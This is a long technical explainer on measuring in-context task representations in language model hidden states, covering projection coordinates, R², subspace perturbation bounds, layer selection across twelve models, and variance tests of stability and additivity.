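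Yan and colleagues compute the coordinates by subtracting one task's vector, the anchor, from the other task vectors and from the state. With the past tense as the anchor, the differences are (3, 0, −3, 0) for French, (0, 3, −3, 0) for antonyms, and (2.1, 0.6, −2.7, 0.5) for the state. Ordinary least squares fits the state's difference with weights of 0.7 for French and 0.2 for antonyms, and the anchor receives the remaining 0.1. When Θ has the full K − 1 dimensions, the pseudoinverse gives the same coordinates more directly. It returns the weights with the smallest norm, Θ⁺x, which always sum to zero, and adding 1/K to each gives the task coordinates. In the example, Θ⁺x is about (0.37, −0.13, −0.23), and adding ⅓ gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

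Coordinates that sum to one can still be negative or greater than one. For example, a state that lies past the French average on the line from the grand mean has a French coordinate above one and at least one negative coordinate. Yan and colleagues sometimes add a step that forces the coordinates to be nonnegative. A later section covers this step and the interpretation of the coordinates as probabilities.

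### Projection R²

Projection R² is the squared length of the projection divided by the squared length of the centred state:

R² = ‖Px‖²/‖x‖² = 1 − ‖x − Px‖²/‖x‖².

For x = (1.1, −0.4, −0.7, 0.5), the squared length is 1.86 for the projection and 2.11 for the whole state, so R² = 0.88. R² is also the squared cosine of the angle between the state and the plane, and that angle is about 20 degrees here.

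The state (3.2, 1.9, 2.9, 1.5) becomes (0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 1.5) after centring. Its coordinates are 0.4 for French and 0.3 for each of the other tasks. French has the largest coordinate even though the task subspace represents almost nothing of this state. The projection has a squared length of 0.06 out of a total of 2.31, which gives an R² of 0.03 and an angle to the plane of about 81 degrees.

Here the nearly equal coordinates are a warning sign, because they place the state close to the grand mean within the plane. But R² can also be low when the coordinates are very unequal. If the fourth number of the earlier state were 5 instead of 0.5, the state's coordinates would still be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, since P discards the fourth number, but R² would fall from 0.88 to 0.07.

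Yan and colleagues found a milder version of this in their persona experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After 16 statements from the "psychopathy" persona, the coordinate for that persona averaged 0.60, well above the 0.19 and 0.21 of the other two, but R² was only 0.16, so most of the centred state lay outside the plane. After 128 statements, the coordinate was 0.95 and R² was 0.72. The 84% missing at 16 statements could be noise, but it could also contain information about the wording of the statements or anything else that the three persona vectors do not capture.

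Whether an R² is impressive depends partly on the number of dimensions. A random direction in a d-dimensional space has an expected R² of (K − 1)/d, where K is the number of tasks. With three tasks and the small models' 128-dimensional hidden states, the expected R² is 2/128, or about 0.016. Adding irrelevant tasks increases R² slightly, even if their vectors are random.

R² also depends on whether the researcher averages hidden states before projecting them. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a task vector has a squared length of 50 and single states vary around their task's average with a total variance of 300. If nearly all of that variation lies outside the plane, a single state has an R² of roughly 50/350 = 0.14. Averaging 64 states reduces the variation to about 4.7, which raises R² to 50/54.7 = 0.91. Yan and colleagues averaged hidden states over 64 sequences at each position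 in the small models to draw how the states move through the plane as the context grows. This makes the typical state's movement easier to see, but the resulting R² is a poor measure of how well the plane describes one prompt.

### Why a reported R² can be negative

A share of squared length cannot be negative, but published values of projection R² sometimes are. The reason is a difference in the reference point. For their pretrained models, Yan and colleagues compute

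R² = 1 − ‖h − ĥ‖²/‖h − h̄‖²,

where ĥ is the point nearest to the state h in the plane through the task averages, and h̄ is the mean hidden state over all prompts. If h̄ lies in that plane, it cannot be closer to h than ĥ is, so R² is at least zero. The grand mean of the task averages always lies in the plane. A mean over a different set of prompts generally does not.

Suppose the evaluation also includes prompts whose fourth number is large, so that the mean over all prompts is (3, 2, 3, 1). The state (3.2, 1.9, 2.9, 1.5) has a squared distance of 2.25 from the plane but only 0.31 from this mean. Its R² is now 1 − 2.25/0.31 = −6.3, although neither the state nor the plane has changed. The overall mean would predict this state much more accurately than the nearest mixture of tasks would.

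The negative values that Yan and colleagues report are much closer to zero. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest of their 12 pretrained models, R² was −0.05 for unfamiliar tasks and −0.12 for ordinary prose. These values mean about the same as zero would, that the task averages do not help describe the states. Using the grand mean as the reference would keep R² between 0 and 1, but R² would no longer show whether the plane improves on the overall mean. Either choice is reasonable, but values computed with different references are not comparable.

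### From errors in the vectors to errors in the subspace

The estimated task vectors contain sampling error, which tilts the subspace. Classical perturbation theory limits the tilt. Let E be the difference between the estimated and the true Θ, and let ‖E‖ be the largest length E can give to a combination of columns whose weights have a total squared size of one. Let σ be the smallest nonzero singular value of Θ, and let φ be the largest angle between a direction in one subspace and the nearest direction in the other. If both matrices have K − 1 dimensions, then

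sin φ ≤ ‖E‖/σ.

This is a special case of a theorem by Wedin. The better-known Davis–Kahan theorem applies to symmetric matrices, and *Community Detection from Aggregated Relational Data* (2026) explains that Wedin's is the counterpart for rectangular ones such as Θ. Both are known as "sin Θ theorems", where Θ here stands for the angles between the subspaces. In the form given by *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016), the denominator is a gap between the kept singular values and the rest. The only remaining singular value of a centred Θ is zero, so the gap is σ.

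The true σ is unknown, but a one-sided version in *An exact sin Θ formula for matrix perturbation analysis and its applications* (2020) uses the smallest nonzero singular value of the estimated matrix instead. A bound that depends only on the true values is more convenient for planning an experiment before any data exist. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) provides one, with a larger constant.

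With n prompts per task and a within-task variance S, the error in each average has an expected squared length of S/n. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the errors of different tasks are usually almost perpendicular, so ‖E‖ is about √(S/n). With S = 300 and n = 100, this is about 1.7. If three task vectors each have a squared length of 50 and are spread evenly in their plane, both nonzero singular values are √75, or about 8.7. The bound gives sin φ ≤ 0.2, an angle of at most about 12 degrees. With 400 prompts per task, the limit would be about 6 degrees.

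The bound covers every kind of error in Θ, but a researcher can usually estimate only the sampling error and not, for example, the error caused by imbalanced vocabulary. The bound also does not limit how far the task vectors can rotate within the plane.

### Near-duplicate tasks

The bound is weak when σ is small, and two very similar tasks are enough to make σ small. Suppose the example also included an English-to-Spanish task with an average of (5, 1, 2, 0.2). This average differs from the French one only in the fourth number, by 0.2.

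The state (4.1, 1.6, 2.3, 0.5) now has coordinates of −1.8 for French, 2.5 for Spanish, 0.2 for antonyms and 0.1 for the past tense. Only the difference between Spanish and French can account for the 0.5 in the fourth position, and it has to be multiplied by 2.5. If the fourth number were 0.4, the coordinates for French and Spanish would be −1.3 and 2.0. This change of 0.1 in the state shifts each of them by 0.5 but leaves their sum at 0.7. Adding Spanish has raised R² from 0.88 to 1.00, so it looks like an improvement if R² is the only measure.

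The singular values are now 3.7, 3.0, 0.14 and 0. In general, if the averages of two tasks are a distance δ apart, at least one singular value besides the automatic zero is at most δ/√2, which is 0.14 here. Noise in the direction of that singular value changes the coordinates by about seven times its own size (1/0.14). If the two averages were identical, the coordinates would not be unique even with the sum-to-one rule, because any amount could move from the French coordinate to the Spanish one.

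Errors in the task vectors are amplified even more. *On the sensitivity of the subspace predictor to behavioral perturbations* (2026) quotes a standard bound, in which the error in a pseudoinverse is at most a constant times the error in the matrix, divided by the square of the smallest nonzero singular value. When that singular value falls from 3 to 0.14, the bound becomes about 450 times as large. This is a worst case, but it shows why coordinates can become useless while the task vectors still look accurate.

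One remedy is to drop the weak direction by treating 0.14 as zero when computing the pseudoinverse. The coordinates become 0.35 for French, 0.35 for Spanish, 0.20 for antonyms and 0.10 for the past tense. French and Spanish get equal shares because the basis no longer distinguishes them. R² falls to 0.77, but the remaining plane is far more stable. With ‖E‖ = 0.3, the bound limits the tilt of this plane to about 7 degrees, whereas for the full three-dimensional subspace it exceeds one and gives no limit. A simpler remedy is to merge French and Spanish into a single translation task, which gives coordinates of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

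Sampling error alone produces singular values of about √(S/n), so a direction at that level may not reflect any real difference between the tasks and is a candidate for dropping. Computing Θ separately from each half of the data helps to decide, since a real direction should appear in both. Whether to keep a weak but real direction depends on the research question. If the direction distinguishes target languages, a researcher who only wants to know whether the model is translating can drop it, but one who wants to know into which language must keep it and collect enough prompts to estimate it well.

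Related tasks are not always near-duplicates. Yan and colleagues also built a six-task basis for Qwen2.5-7B that included both French and Spanish. At layer 20, the mean coordinate for the correct task rose toward one as the prompt gained demonstrations, while the other five stayed near zero. The coordinates for the two languages therefore separated on average. This is weaker evidence about single prompts, because coordinates that vary widely from prompt to prompt can still have a sensible mean. The five-task test identified the task on nearly every prompt in 12 models, but French was its only translation task, so it doesn't show whether single prompts in two languages can be told apart.

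## Choosing the layer and checking the basis on new prompts and unfamiliar tasks

Each layer of a frozen model produces its own averages, and therefore its own task subspace. To choose a layer, Yan and colleagues build a basis at every layer, project the hidden states of new prompts for the same tasks onto that basis, and keep the layer with the highest mean projection R².

The rule takes little compute because a single run of a prompt gives the hidden states at every layer, whereas Hendel and colleagues had to patch a vector into each layer in turn and measure the accuracy. The highest of about 30 noisy R² values tends to be slightly too high, so a careful researcher would choose the layer with one set of new prompts and report R² from another. The error should be small here, since each value is a mean over 720 prompts.

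A more serious weakness of R² is that it would still be high if every French prompt landed near the antonym average. A measure used by Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) in *From Compression to Expansion* would detect this. It divides the average within-task variance of two tasks by the squared distance between their averages, so a low value means tight, well-separated clusters. With the earlier example values (a within-task variance of 300 and three evenly spread task vectors of squared length 50), the squared distance is 150 and the ratio is 2.

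On simple letter and list tasks, this ratio fell through the early layers and rose again in the later ones. The pattern appeared in Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J and Deepseek-coder, and in Mamba, which is not a transformer. Patching in a task vector worked best at the layer with the lowest ratio, which supports choosing a layer by geometry alone. In a model with random weights, the ratio was the same at every layer, so the pattern comes from training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) similarly reports that in small models trained on Markov chains, task vectors for different chains became easier to tell apart as training went on.

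### Results for 12 pretrained models

Yan and colleagues applied their rule to 12 models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The basis contained all 12 word tasks, and they tested with 60 new prompts per task.

They also paired each task with an unfamiliar one that used the same input words. In four of the unfamiliar tasks, the model had to manipulate the input word, for example by giving its first letter ("table" → "t"), capitalising its last letter ("cat" → "caT") or repeating it ("run" → "runrun"). In the other eight, it had to give the original task's answer spelled backwards or in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits.

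| Model | R², included tasks | Selected layer (depth) | R², unfamiliar tasks | R², ordinary prose | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.67 | 13 (54%) | −0.05 | −0.12 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63 | 19 (68%) | 0.12 | 0.03 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59 | 20 (71%) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.57 | 22 (61%) | 0.08 | 0.03 | 74% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.70 | 18 (53%) | 0.41 | 0.38 | 80% |
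| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.54 | 18 (56%) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 66% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.56 | 16 (50%) | 0.06 | 0.00 | 28% |
| SmolLM3-3B-Base | 0.63 | 19 (53%) | 0.11 | 0.05 | 14% |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.57 | 15 (47%) | 0.12 | 0.03 | 53% |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.51 | 15 (42%) | 0.10 | 0.04 | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 13 (41%) | 0.04 | −0.07 | 17% |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 0.55 | 13 (41%) | 0.04 | −0.04 | 8% |

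For the included tasks, the highest R² ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 and always occurred between 41% and 71% of the way through the model. A random direction in these models would have an expected R² of about 0.01 or less. But even for new prompts of the same kind as those that produced the averages, 30–49% of the squared length lay outside the subspace.

For unfamiliar tasks, R² was close to zero in 11 of the 12 models. Failure at the tasks does not fully explain this, since Qwen2.5-7B scored 33% on first letters, 53% on capitalising the last letter and 73% on repeating the word in the earlier three-task experiment.

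The best layer can be well before the middle. For personas, Yan and colleagues used a different rule, choosing the layer where the correct persona's coordinate was furthest above the others. This was layer 6 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 1 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They suggest that a persona takes little computation to recognise because the order of the statements doesn't matter, so a single attention layer can pool them. The exact choice made little difference in Llama, where the correct persona's mean coordinate was 0.96 at layer 6 and still about 0.93 at layer 12.

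### The prose baseline and Gemma-3-4B

An R² of 0.1 or 0.4 for an unfamiliar task is hard to interpret without the R² of unrelated text for comparison. Yan and colleagues therefore projected ordinary sentences ending in a colon onto the same basis and got an R² between −0.12 and 0.05 in 11 models. This baseline relies on only four sentences, repeated to make 60 prompts. The repeats add no information, because a frozen model produces the same hidden state each time it processes the same sentence.

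In Gemma-3-4B, prose had an R² of 0.38, almost as high as the 0.41 for unfamiliar tasks. Yan and colleagues attribute this high baseline to a large component that Gemma's hidden states share along one direction for any input. Subtracting the mean would remove a component of constant size, so this one presumably varies in size between prompts. If it also differs between the task averages, the task subspace will include part of the shared direction, and any text that varies along that direction will have a high R². For example, if a centred prose state has a length of 8 along the shared direction and 10 in all other directions combined, a subspace containing only the shared direction gives it an R² of 64/164 = 0.39.

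Gemma is the only model in the group that also processes images, but Yan and colleagues don't try to explain why it differs. Its included tasks still scored well above prose, and its coordinates still identified the right task. But a fixed threshold, such as treating any R² above 0.3 as a sign of an included task, would work in the other 11 models and fail in Gemma.

Subtracting the prose baseline makes the models easier to compare. It leaves Gemma with 0.32 for included tasks and about 0.04 for unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.47–0.79 and 0.05–0.11 for the other models. But the difference between two R² values is not a share of variance. Qwen2.5-0.5B's value for included tasks rises from 0.67 to 0.79 only because its baseline is negative, meaning the basis describes prose worse than the overall mean does. Reporting the prose R² alongside the others is safer than subtracting it.

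### Why the peak lies near the middle

Yan and colleagues used regression to find out what each layer contains in the small Markov model with three tasks, whose six layers are numbered 0 to 5. They recorded hidden states late in 8,192 sequences and predicted each state from the task label, the current token and the model's output scores. The output scores are the six numbers the model converts into probabilities for the next symbol.

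These predictors overlap, since the output depends on both the task and the token. The regression therefore measures what each one adds to the other two, as a share of what those two leave unexplained:

partial R² = (R² with all three − R² without this one)/(1 − R² without this one).

If the token and the output scores explain 80% of the variance and adding the task label raises this to 94%, the task's partial R² is 0.14/0.20 = 0.70.

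| Predictor | Layers 0–1 | Layer 2 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task label | 0.03–0.05 | about 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Output scores | 0.04–0.05 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Current token | about 0.9 | about 0.9 | 0.73 |

The task's own contribution is still near 0.70 at layer 3, then declines as the contribution of the output scores grows. Yan and colleagues tentatively describe three stages: the early layers gather statistics from the context, the middle layers hold the task as a separate component, and the last layers turn the task and the token into a prediction. The task label adds less at the end because much of the information about the task is now part of the output scores, not because the model has lost it.

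The 0.86 is the share of the variance left over by the other two predictors that the output scores explain, not their share of the variance in the whole hidden state. All three predictors together explain 92–97% of the total variance, so the output scores add between 18 and 49 percentage points at layer 5. The 0.86 is also partly expected, because the model computes its output scores directly from the layer-5 state.

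Larger models show signs of the same sequence. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) used gradient descent to train vectors that make a model perform a task without demonstrations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector added at an early layer affected the predicted words only several layers later, while one added at a late layer affected them immediately. The shift from delayed to immediate effect came between layers 18 and 20, where the hidden states of ordinary prompts with demonstrations also began to point toward the answer words. The R² rule selects layer 13 in this model, a few layers before that shift.

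### Whether the averages reflect the task or its words

The averages could separate the tasks by vocabulary alone, because past-tense prompts are full of verbs and capital-city prompts are full of countries.

The unfamiliar tasks help test whether the basis mainly captures the input words, because they keep those words. If it did, "run → runrun" would have nearly as high an R² as "run → ran". But R² on the unfamiliar tasks was only 0.04–0.11 higher than on prose, which shares neither the words nor the format.

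This comparison is not sufficient by itself, because R² can fall when a state gains a large component outside the subspace, even if the part inside is unchanged. The coordinates show that the part inside also changed. In a five-task basis, the mean coordinate of the correct task was about 0.95 for included tasks, while the largest coordinate for unfamiliar tasks was 0.37–0.51. The input words alone are therefore not enough to place a state near a task's average.

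The answer words remain a possible explanation. The unfamiliar tasks replace "ran" with "runrun" and French words with single letters, so the task and the answer vocabulary change together. An average for English to French might partly encode the presence of French words in the prompt. Yang, Cho and colleagues found that their trained vectors for two reasoning tasks with the same set of answers were relatively similar, and that how well a vector worked on other tasks depended on whether those tasks shared its answers. This makes the concern reasonable for averages too, though they may behave differently from trained vectors.

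The letter tasks of Jiang and colleagues provide a better control. Copying a letter, giving the next one and giving the previous one all used the same query and the same alphabet for inputs and answers. In a comparison of two tasks, the hidden states were the same without demonstrations and moved in different directions as demonstrations were added. When inputs and answers were unrelated, the usual pattern across layers disappeared. The separation in these tasks therefore depends on the relation between input and answer. A similar control for the word tasks would use the same English words in every prompt and compare tasks with English answers, such as synonyms and antonyms.

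### High R² with low accuracy

A high R² does not show that a model can perform the tasks. Meta-Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base had similar R² values, 0.55 and 0.57, but their median accuracies were 8% and 74%. Across the 12 models, the correlation between R² and median accuracy is 0.04. Without Gemma it is about −0.3, which is not reliably different from zero with 11 models.

However, some of the lowest accuracies may be misleading. Yang, Cho and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B averaged just under 80% with eight demonstrations on seven datasets, including antonyms and capitals. Yan and colleagues used different datasets and found a median of only 17% for the same model, even with 20 demonstrations.

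The prompt format could be part of the reason. Yan and colleagues describe the colon after the query as the second-to-last token, so another token, probably a space, comes after it. Many tokenizers attach a space to the beginning of the next word, so a separate space at the end of the prompt can make the expected first token unlikely, even if the model would otherwise answer correctly. This would lower the measured accuracy without affecting R², because a token after the colon cannot change the hidden state at the colon. Removing the space and scoring complete answers would test this possible explanation.

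Even with perfect scoring, recognising a task and performing it are different abilities. A model may clearly represent "translate into French" without knowing the French word. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) identifies two properties of hidden states that govern accuracy in classification tasks: separability and alignment. Clear task averages are closer to separability than to alignment, and do not guarantee that the later layers will produce the right word.

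In narrower comparisons, clearer task representations tend to go with better performance. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* reports that the quality of a model's task encoding predicts how well it performs the task. In Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, Jiang and colleagues found that larger models had both tighter task clusters and higher accuracy. Across the three Qwen2.5 models in the table, however, R² falls from 0.67 to 0.59 as size and accuracy increase. R² is therefore more useful for comparing layers of one model than for ranking different models.

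### Why unfamiliar tasks fall outside the subspace

A model that handles new tasks well needs more room than a few task vectors provide. A six-sided die has six probabilities that sum to one, so it can vary in five independent ways, while three task vectors span only a plane. Yan and colleagues prove a lower bound on how far some hidden states must lie from the task subspace if the model predicts new tasks accurately. For dice, the argument runs as follows:

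1. Choose many new dice, each differing from all the others by at least some minimum amount. Halving that amount makes room for about 2⁵ = 32 times as many dice.
2. Accurate predictions for these dice must also differ. If the later layers are smooth, so that a small change in the hidden state causes only a small change in the prediction, the hidden states must lie a certain distance apart.
3. In a bounded part of a plane, halving the distance between points makes room for only about 2² = 4 times as many. With fine enough spacing, the hidden states no longer fit, and some must lie outside the plane.

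In its simplified form, the result is

largest distance from the subspace ≥ (c − δ)/L − C/(2^(d/k) − 1).

Here d is the number of independent ways in which the predictions vary, and k is the dimension of the subspace. The prediction error is at most δ, and L limits how quickly predictions change with the hidden state. The constant c reflects how much the predictions vary across the new tasks, and C is the spread of their hidden states. The second term shrinks quickly as d/k grows, so the bound is strongest when predictions across the family of tasks vary in many more independent ways than the subspace has dimensions.

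The simplified formula gives no useful bound for three dice tasks. Hidden states that support such varied predictions must be spread out, and with perfect predictions this makes C at least 8c/L. The right-hand side can then be positive only if d/k is above about 3.2, but here d/k is 5/2 = 2.5. The full theorem also covers finer spacings and can still give a positive distance. Neither version implies that the states must be perpendicular to the subspace or that every new task must fall outside it.

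The bound also doesn't apply to a model that predicts new tasks poorly. Such a model can make predictions for every new die as if it were a mixture of the dice it was trained on, and its hidden states can stay in the plane. Yan and colleagues observed this in models trained on few tasks. In all their models, R² for unfamiliar tasks was high early in training. It remained high when there were few minor tasks and fell toward zero when there were many.

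The predictions changed along with the geometry. Yan and colleagues compared each model with two ideal predictors. One covers only the training tasks and weights them by their posterior probability. The other allows any possible task and uses counts from the context. For example, after t die rolls with n sixes, this counting predictor gives a six on the next roll a probability of (n + 1)/(t + 6). For Markov chains, the standard model became closer to the counting predictor at about 150 minor tasks. A narrower model with 32 numbers per hidden state switched at about 32 tasks, and a wider one with 512 switched at about 390.

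Adding tasks had an indirect effect: the minor tasks shared a fixed 10% of the training data, so each new task left less data for the others. When Yan and colleagues kept each task's share constant, the model continued to rely on known tasks at every number of tasks they tested, up to 256. "Training diversity" here therefore means having many tasks, with too little data on each to memorise it.

The switch came with fewer minor tasks when the chains had longer memory. With eight symbols and longer training, the switch came at about 360 minor tasks when the next symbol depended on one previous symbol, about 70 when it depended on two, and about 10 when it depended on three. The bound suggests this trend, since longer memory makes the family of possible tasks much richer. However, these results describe predictions and don't directly measure distance from the subspace.

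### Comparison with random subspaces

Two random planes in the small models' hidden-state space overlap by only about 0.016, so a low R² would be unsurprising even if no separation had developed during training. Yan and colleagues therefore checked whether it had. In a Markov model with 1,024 minor tasks, they searched the whole hidden-state space for the two directions that mattered most for predicting unfamiliar chains, then measured how much these directions overlapped with the task subspace.

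During the first 3,000 of 30,000 training steps, the overlap at a middle layer was 0.08–0.14, or 5 to 9 times chance. It later fell to 0.014–0.026, within the range of 0.002–0.043 that covered 95% of 2,000 random planes. Training therefore reduced the overlap to chance level but did not make the directions closer to perpendicular than random ones. At layers 0 and 1, the overlap was still 0.145 and 0.079 when training ended, which fits the idea that the early layers perform computations common to all tasks.

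The part of an unfamiliar state that lies in the task subspace still carries some information about the task. In the same model, the transition frequencies of a new chain predicted its task coordinates with an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.05 for random directions outside the subspace. A new chain that resembles a known one tends to move the hidden state toward that known task's average. The coordinates can therefore show which known tasks a new one resembles, even when they describe only a small part of the state.

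### Unfamiliar tasks and familiar tasks left out of the basis

A low R² means that the included tasks describe the state poorly. The task isn't necessarily new to the model, because a familiar task can also lie outside the basis.

Suppose each task adds its own component to the hidden state, and these components are perpendicular and equally long. If we build a basis from three tasks and project the average of a fourth, equally familiar task onto it, the R² is exactly zero. This is because subtracting the grand mean of the three tasks leaves the fourth component minus a third of each of the others, which is perpendicular to all three centered task vectors.

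A familiar task that is not in the basis can also score highly if it resembles one that is. In the invented example from the previous section, the English-to-Spanish average was (5, 1, 2, 0.2). Relative to the three-task grand mean it is (2, −1, −1, 0.2), and its R² is 6/6.04 = 0.99, even though the basis includes French but not Spanish. So R² depends on how similar a task is to those in the basis, whether or not the model has seen the task before.

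The prose baseline supports this. Ordinary sentences are the most familiar text a language model receives, yet their R² was near zero in 11 models. Prose is not a word task, but one of the tasks labeled unfamiliar also looks fairly familiar, so the label is partly a guess. That task is to give the first letter of a word, which is almost the same as a task that Yang, Cho and colleagues took from Todd's collection, in which the model gives the first letter as a capital.

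In the small models, the training tasks are known, and the closest available test of a training task missing from the basis is the 1,024 minor tasks. Suppressing the task subspace at the middle layers had little effect on predictions for either minor or new tasks. However, the model saw too little of each minor task to memorise it, so the result doesn't show what happens to a task the model knows well.

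The 12 pretrained models would allow a more direct test. A researcher could build the basis from 11 word tasks, project new prompts for the twelfth onto it, and repeat this for each task. If the omitted tasks scored as low as reversed spelling and leetspeak, the researcher could not use R² to distinguish a new task from one left out of the basis. If they scored clearly higher, the difference might be useful, but the researcher would still have to check that it didn't come from similar vocabulary or closely related tasks.

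## Testing whether the task explains the hidden state

An average over many hidden states can be precise and still describe none of them well. Yan and colleagues identify two properties that give a task average a clear meaning. *Stability* means that, with enough context, the task and the current token almost completely determine the hidden state. *Additivity* means the task and the token have separate effects on it that add together. Both are properties of the trained model rather than of the averaging procedure, so researchers have to measure them.

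### Stability and additivity as formulas

Let h be the hidden state at a late position in some layer. Let mₖₐ be the mean of h over all sequences that come from task k and have a as their current token. Stability requires that, as the context grows,

average of ‖h − mₖₐ‖² → 0.

Additivity requires that

average of ‖h − (m̄ + θₖ + νₐ)‖² → 0,

where m̄ is the grand mean at that position, θₖ is the task vector, and νₐ is the *token effect*, the contribution of the current token whatever the task.

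Stability is plausible for dice, regression and Markov chains, where the best prediction depends only on the task and the current token. But training doesn't force a model to discard information it no longer needs, and later positions may still use that information through attention.

Additivity implies stability. For any fixed vector v, the squared distances for one pairing of task and token split into two parts:

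average of ‖h − v‖² = average of ‖h − mₖₐ‖² + ‖mₖₐ − v‖².

If v is m̄ + θₖ + νₐ, additivity makes the left side go to zero. Neither term on the right can be negative, so both must also go to zero. The first is the quantity in the definition of stability, so additivity implies stability. The reverse does not hold. A model with a fixed hidden state for each pairing of task and token, and no regular relation between the pairings, would be stable but not additive.

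Stability also doesn't guarantee that the task vectors exist as long-context limits. The means mₖₐ could keep drifting as the sequence gets longer, even if individual states stay close to them. In one of their proofs, Yan and colleagues therefore separately assume that these means converge.

If stability fails, the average may be far from every state it summarises. Suppose something early in the text puts half of a task's states at −10 and the other half at +10. The average is 0, but no state is near 0. Splitting the dataset at random would not reveal this, because the average of each part would also be close to 0.

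If stability holds and additivity fails, the difference between the task averages is an average of shifts that vary by token. Suppose changing from task A to task B moves the hidden state by 4 at one token and by 8 at another. If the two tokens are equally common, the difference between the task averages is 6, which matches neither shift.

### The variance test

Yan and colleagues measure both properties with a two-way analysis of variance, a standard method for dividing variation among two factors and their combination. Each pairing of a task with a token is a *cell*, and all cells have equal weight.

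1. Record hidden states at one layer and one position, and sort them into cells.
2. Compute the mean of each cell, then average the cell means to get the grand mean.
3. Compute the average squared distance between single states and their own cell's mean. Divided by the total variance, this gives the *unexplained share*. A low value supports stability.
4. Average the cell means for each task and subtract the grand mean to get the task effects. Do the same for each token.
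5. Predict every cell mean as the grand mean plus a task effect plus a token effect. The prediction errors are the *interaction*. Their squared lengths, divided by the squared distances of the cell means from the grand mean, give the *interaction share*. A low value supports additivity.

Suppose each hidden state is a single number, and the cell means for two tokens are 1 and 3 under task A and 5 and 7 under task B. The grand mean is 4, the task effects are −2 and +2, and the token effects are −1 and +1. Adding the grand mean, task effect and token effect reproduces every cell mean exactly (for example, 4 − 2 − 1 = 1), so there is no interaction.

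Now change the 7 to 11:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Task mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Task B | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| Token mean | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The task effects are now −3 and +3, and the token effects are −2 and +2. The predicted cell means are 0, 4, 6 and 10. Each differs from the actual mean by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4. The squared distances of the actual cell means from 5 are 16, 4, 0 and 36, which add up to 56. The interaction share is therefore 4/56, or 7%. Although this share is small, the difference between the tasks is twice as large at the second token (8) as at the first (4).

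Now suppose each state lies 2 above or 2 below its cell's mean. The variance within cells is then 4 and the variance of the cell means is 56/4 = 14, so the unexplained share is 4/(4 + 14), or 22%. The interaction share is still 7% because it uses only the cell means. A real hidden state has many numbers, so each squared distance is a sum over all of them.

The unexplained share can be low even when the task has no effect. If both tasks had cell means of 3 for one token and 7 for the other, with no scatter within cells, the unexplained share would be zero even though the token accounted for all the variation.

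Regression needs a different version of the test because its inputs are continuous and never repeat. Yan and colleagues fit each hidden state as a constant for its task plus a linear function of the current input x. The additive model uses the same matrix B for every task, and the full model allows a separate Bₖ for each. The interaction share is the part of the full model's R² that disappears when all tasks share one matrix. Because the fit is linear, a nonlinear dependence on x, such as on the length of the vector, would count as unexplained even if x determined the hidden state perfectly.

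### Results by layer

Yan and colleagues applied the test to models trained on three tasks, at the last position of the sequence.

| Layer | Dice: unexplained | Dice: interaction | Markov: unexplained | Markov: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 3.7% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.6% | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 42.0% |
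| 5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 51.2% |

The unexplained share was between 4.0% and 8.4% in the six reported regression layers. The interaction share was below 0.1% at layers 4 and 6, then rose to 0.7% at layer 8, 4.0% at layer 10, 8.1% at layer 12 and 11.7% at layer 14.

Stability therefore holds well in all three settings when the context is long. At earlier positions the unexplained share is larger, because the state still lies between the task averages. The low unexplained share in the first layers is weaker evidence that the task explains the state. In the previous section's regression for the Markov model, the task label added almost nothing at layers 0 and 1, so the current token must account for most of the explained variance there.

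The growth of the interaction matches what each model has to predict. The probabilities for the next die roll depend only on the die, so the model never needs to combine the task with the current token. In a Markov chain, the model needs the current token's row of the task's transition table, and in regression it needs the product of the task's weights and the current input. Both quantities depend on the task and the current input together, and must be available by the end of the network.

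Yan and colleagues found that adding the model's output scores to the regression accounted for essentially all of the late interaction in the Markov model. They conclude that the late layers contain the coming prediction rather than a genuine interaction between task and token. But the correct prediction depends on the pairing of task and token, so this explains the source of the interaction without making the hidden state a sum of separate task and token effects. With the two shares combined, such a sum describes about 95% of the total variance at layer 2, 86% at layer 3, 58% at layer 4 and 49% at layer 5. A task average from the last two layers therefore poorly describes the state at any particular token.

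### When the next token depends on a longer memory

In some Markov chains, the next symbol depends on several previous symbols. Such a chain becomes an ordinary one if each block of recent symbols counts as a single token, so the same test applies with blocks in place of tokens. Yan and colleagues tried this on models trained with 64 minor tasks besides the three main ones. The following figures are for layer 3 at the last position:

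| Number of symbols | Memory length | Unexplained, current token only | Unexplained, full memory | Interaction, full memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 16% | 16% | 25% |
| 8 | 2 | 66% | 13% | 1% |
| 8 | 3 | 79% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 5 | 77% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 3 | 48% | 18% | 20% |
| 2 | 5 | 65% | 17% | 20% |
| 2 | 10 | 90% | 8% | 0.5% |

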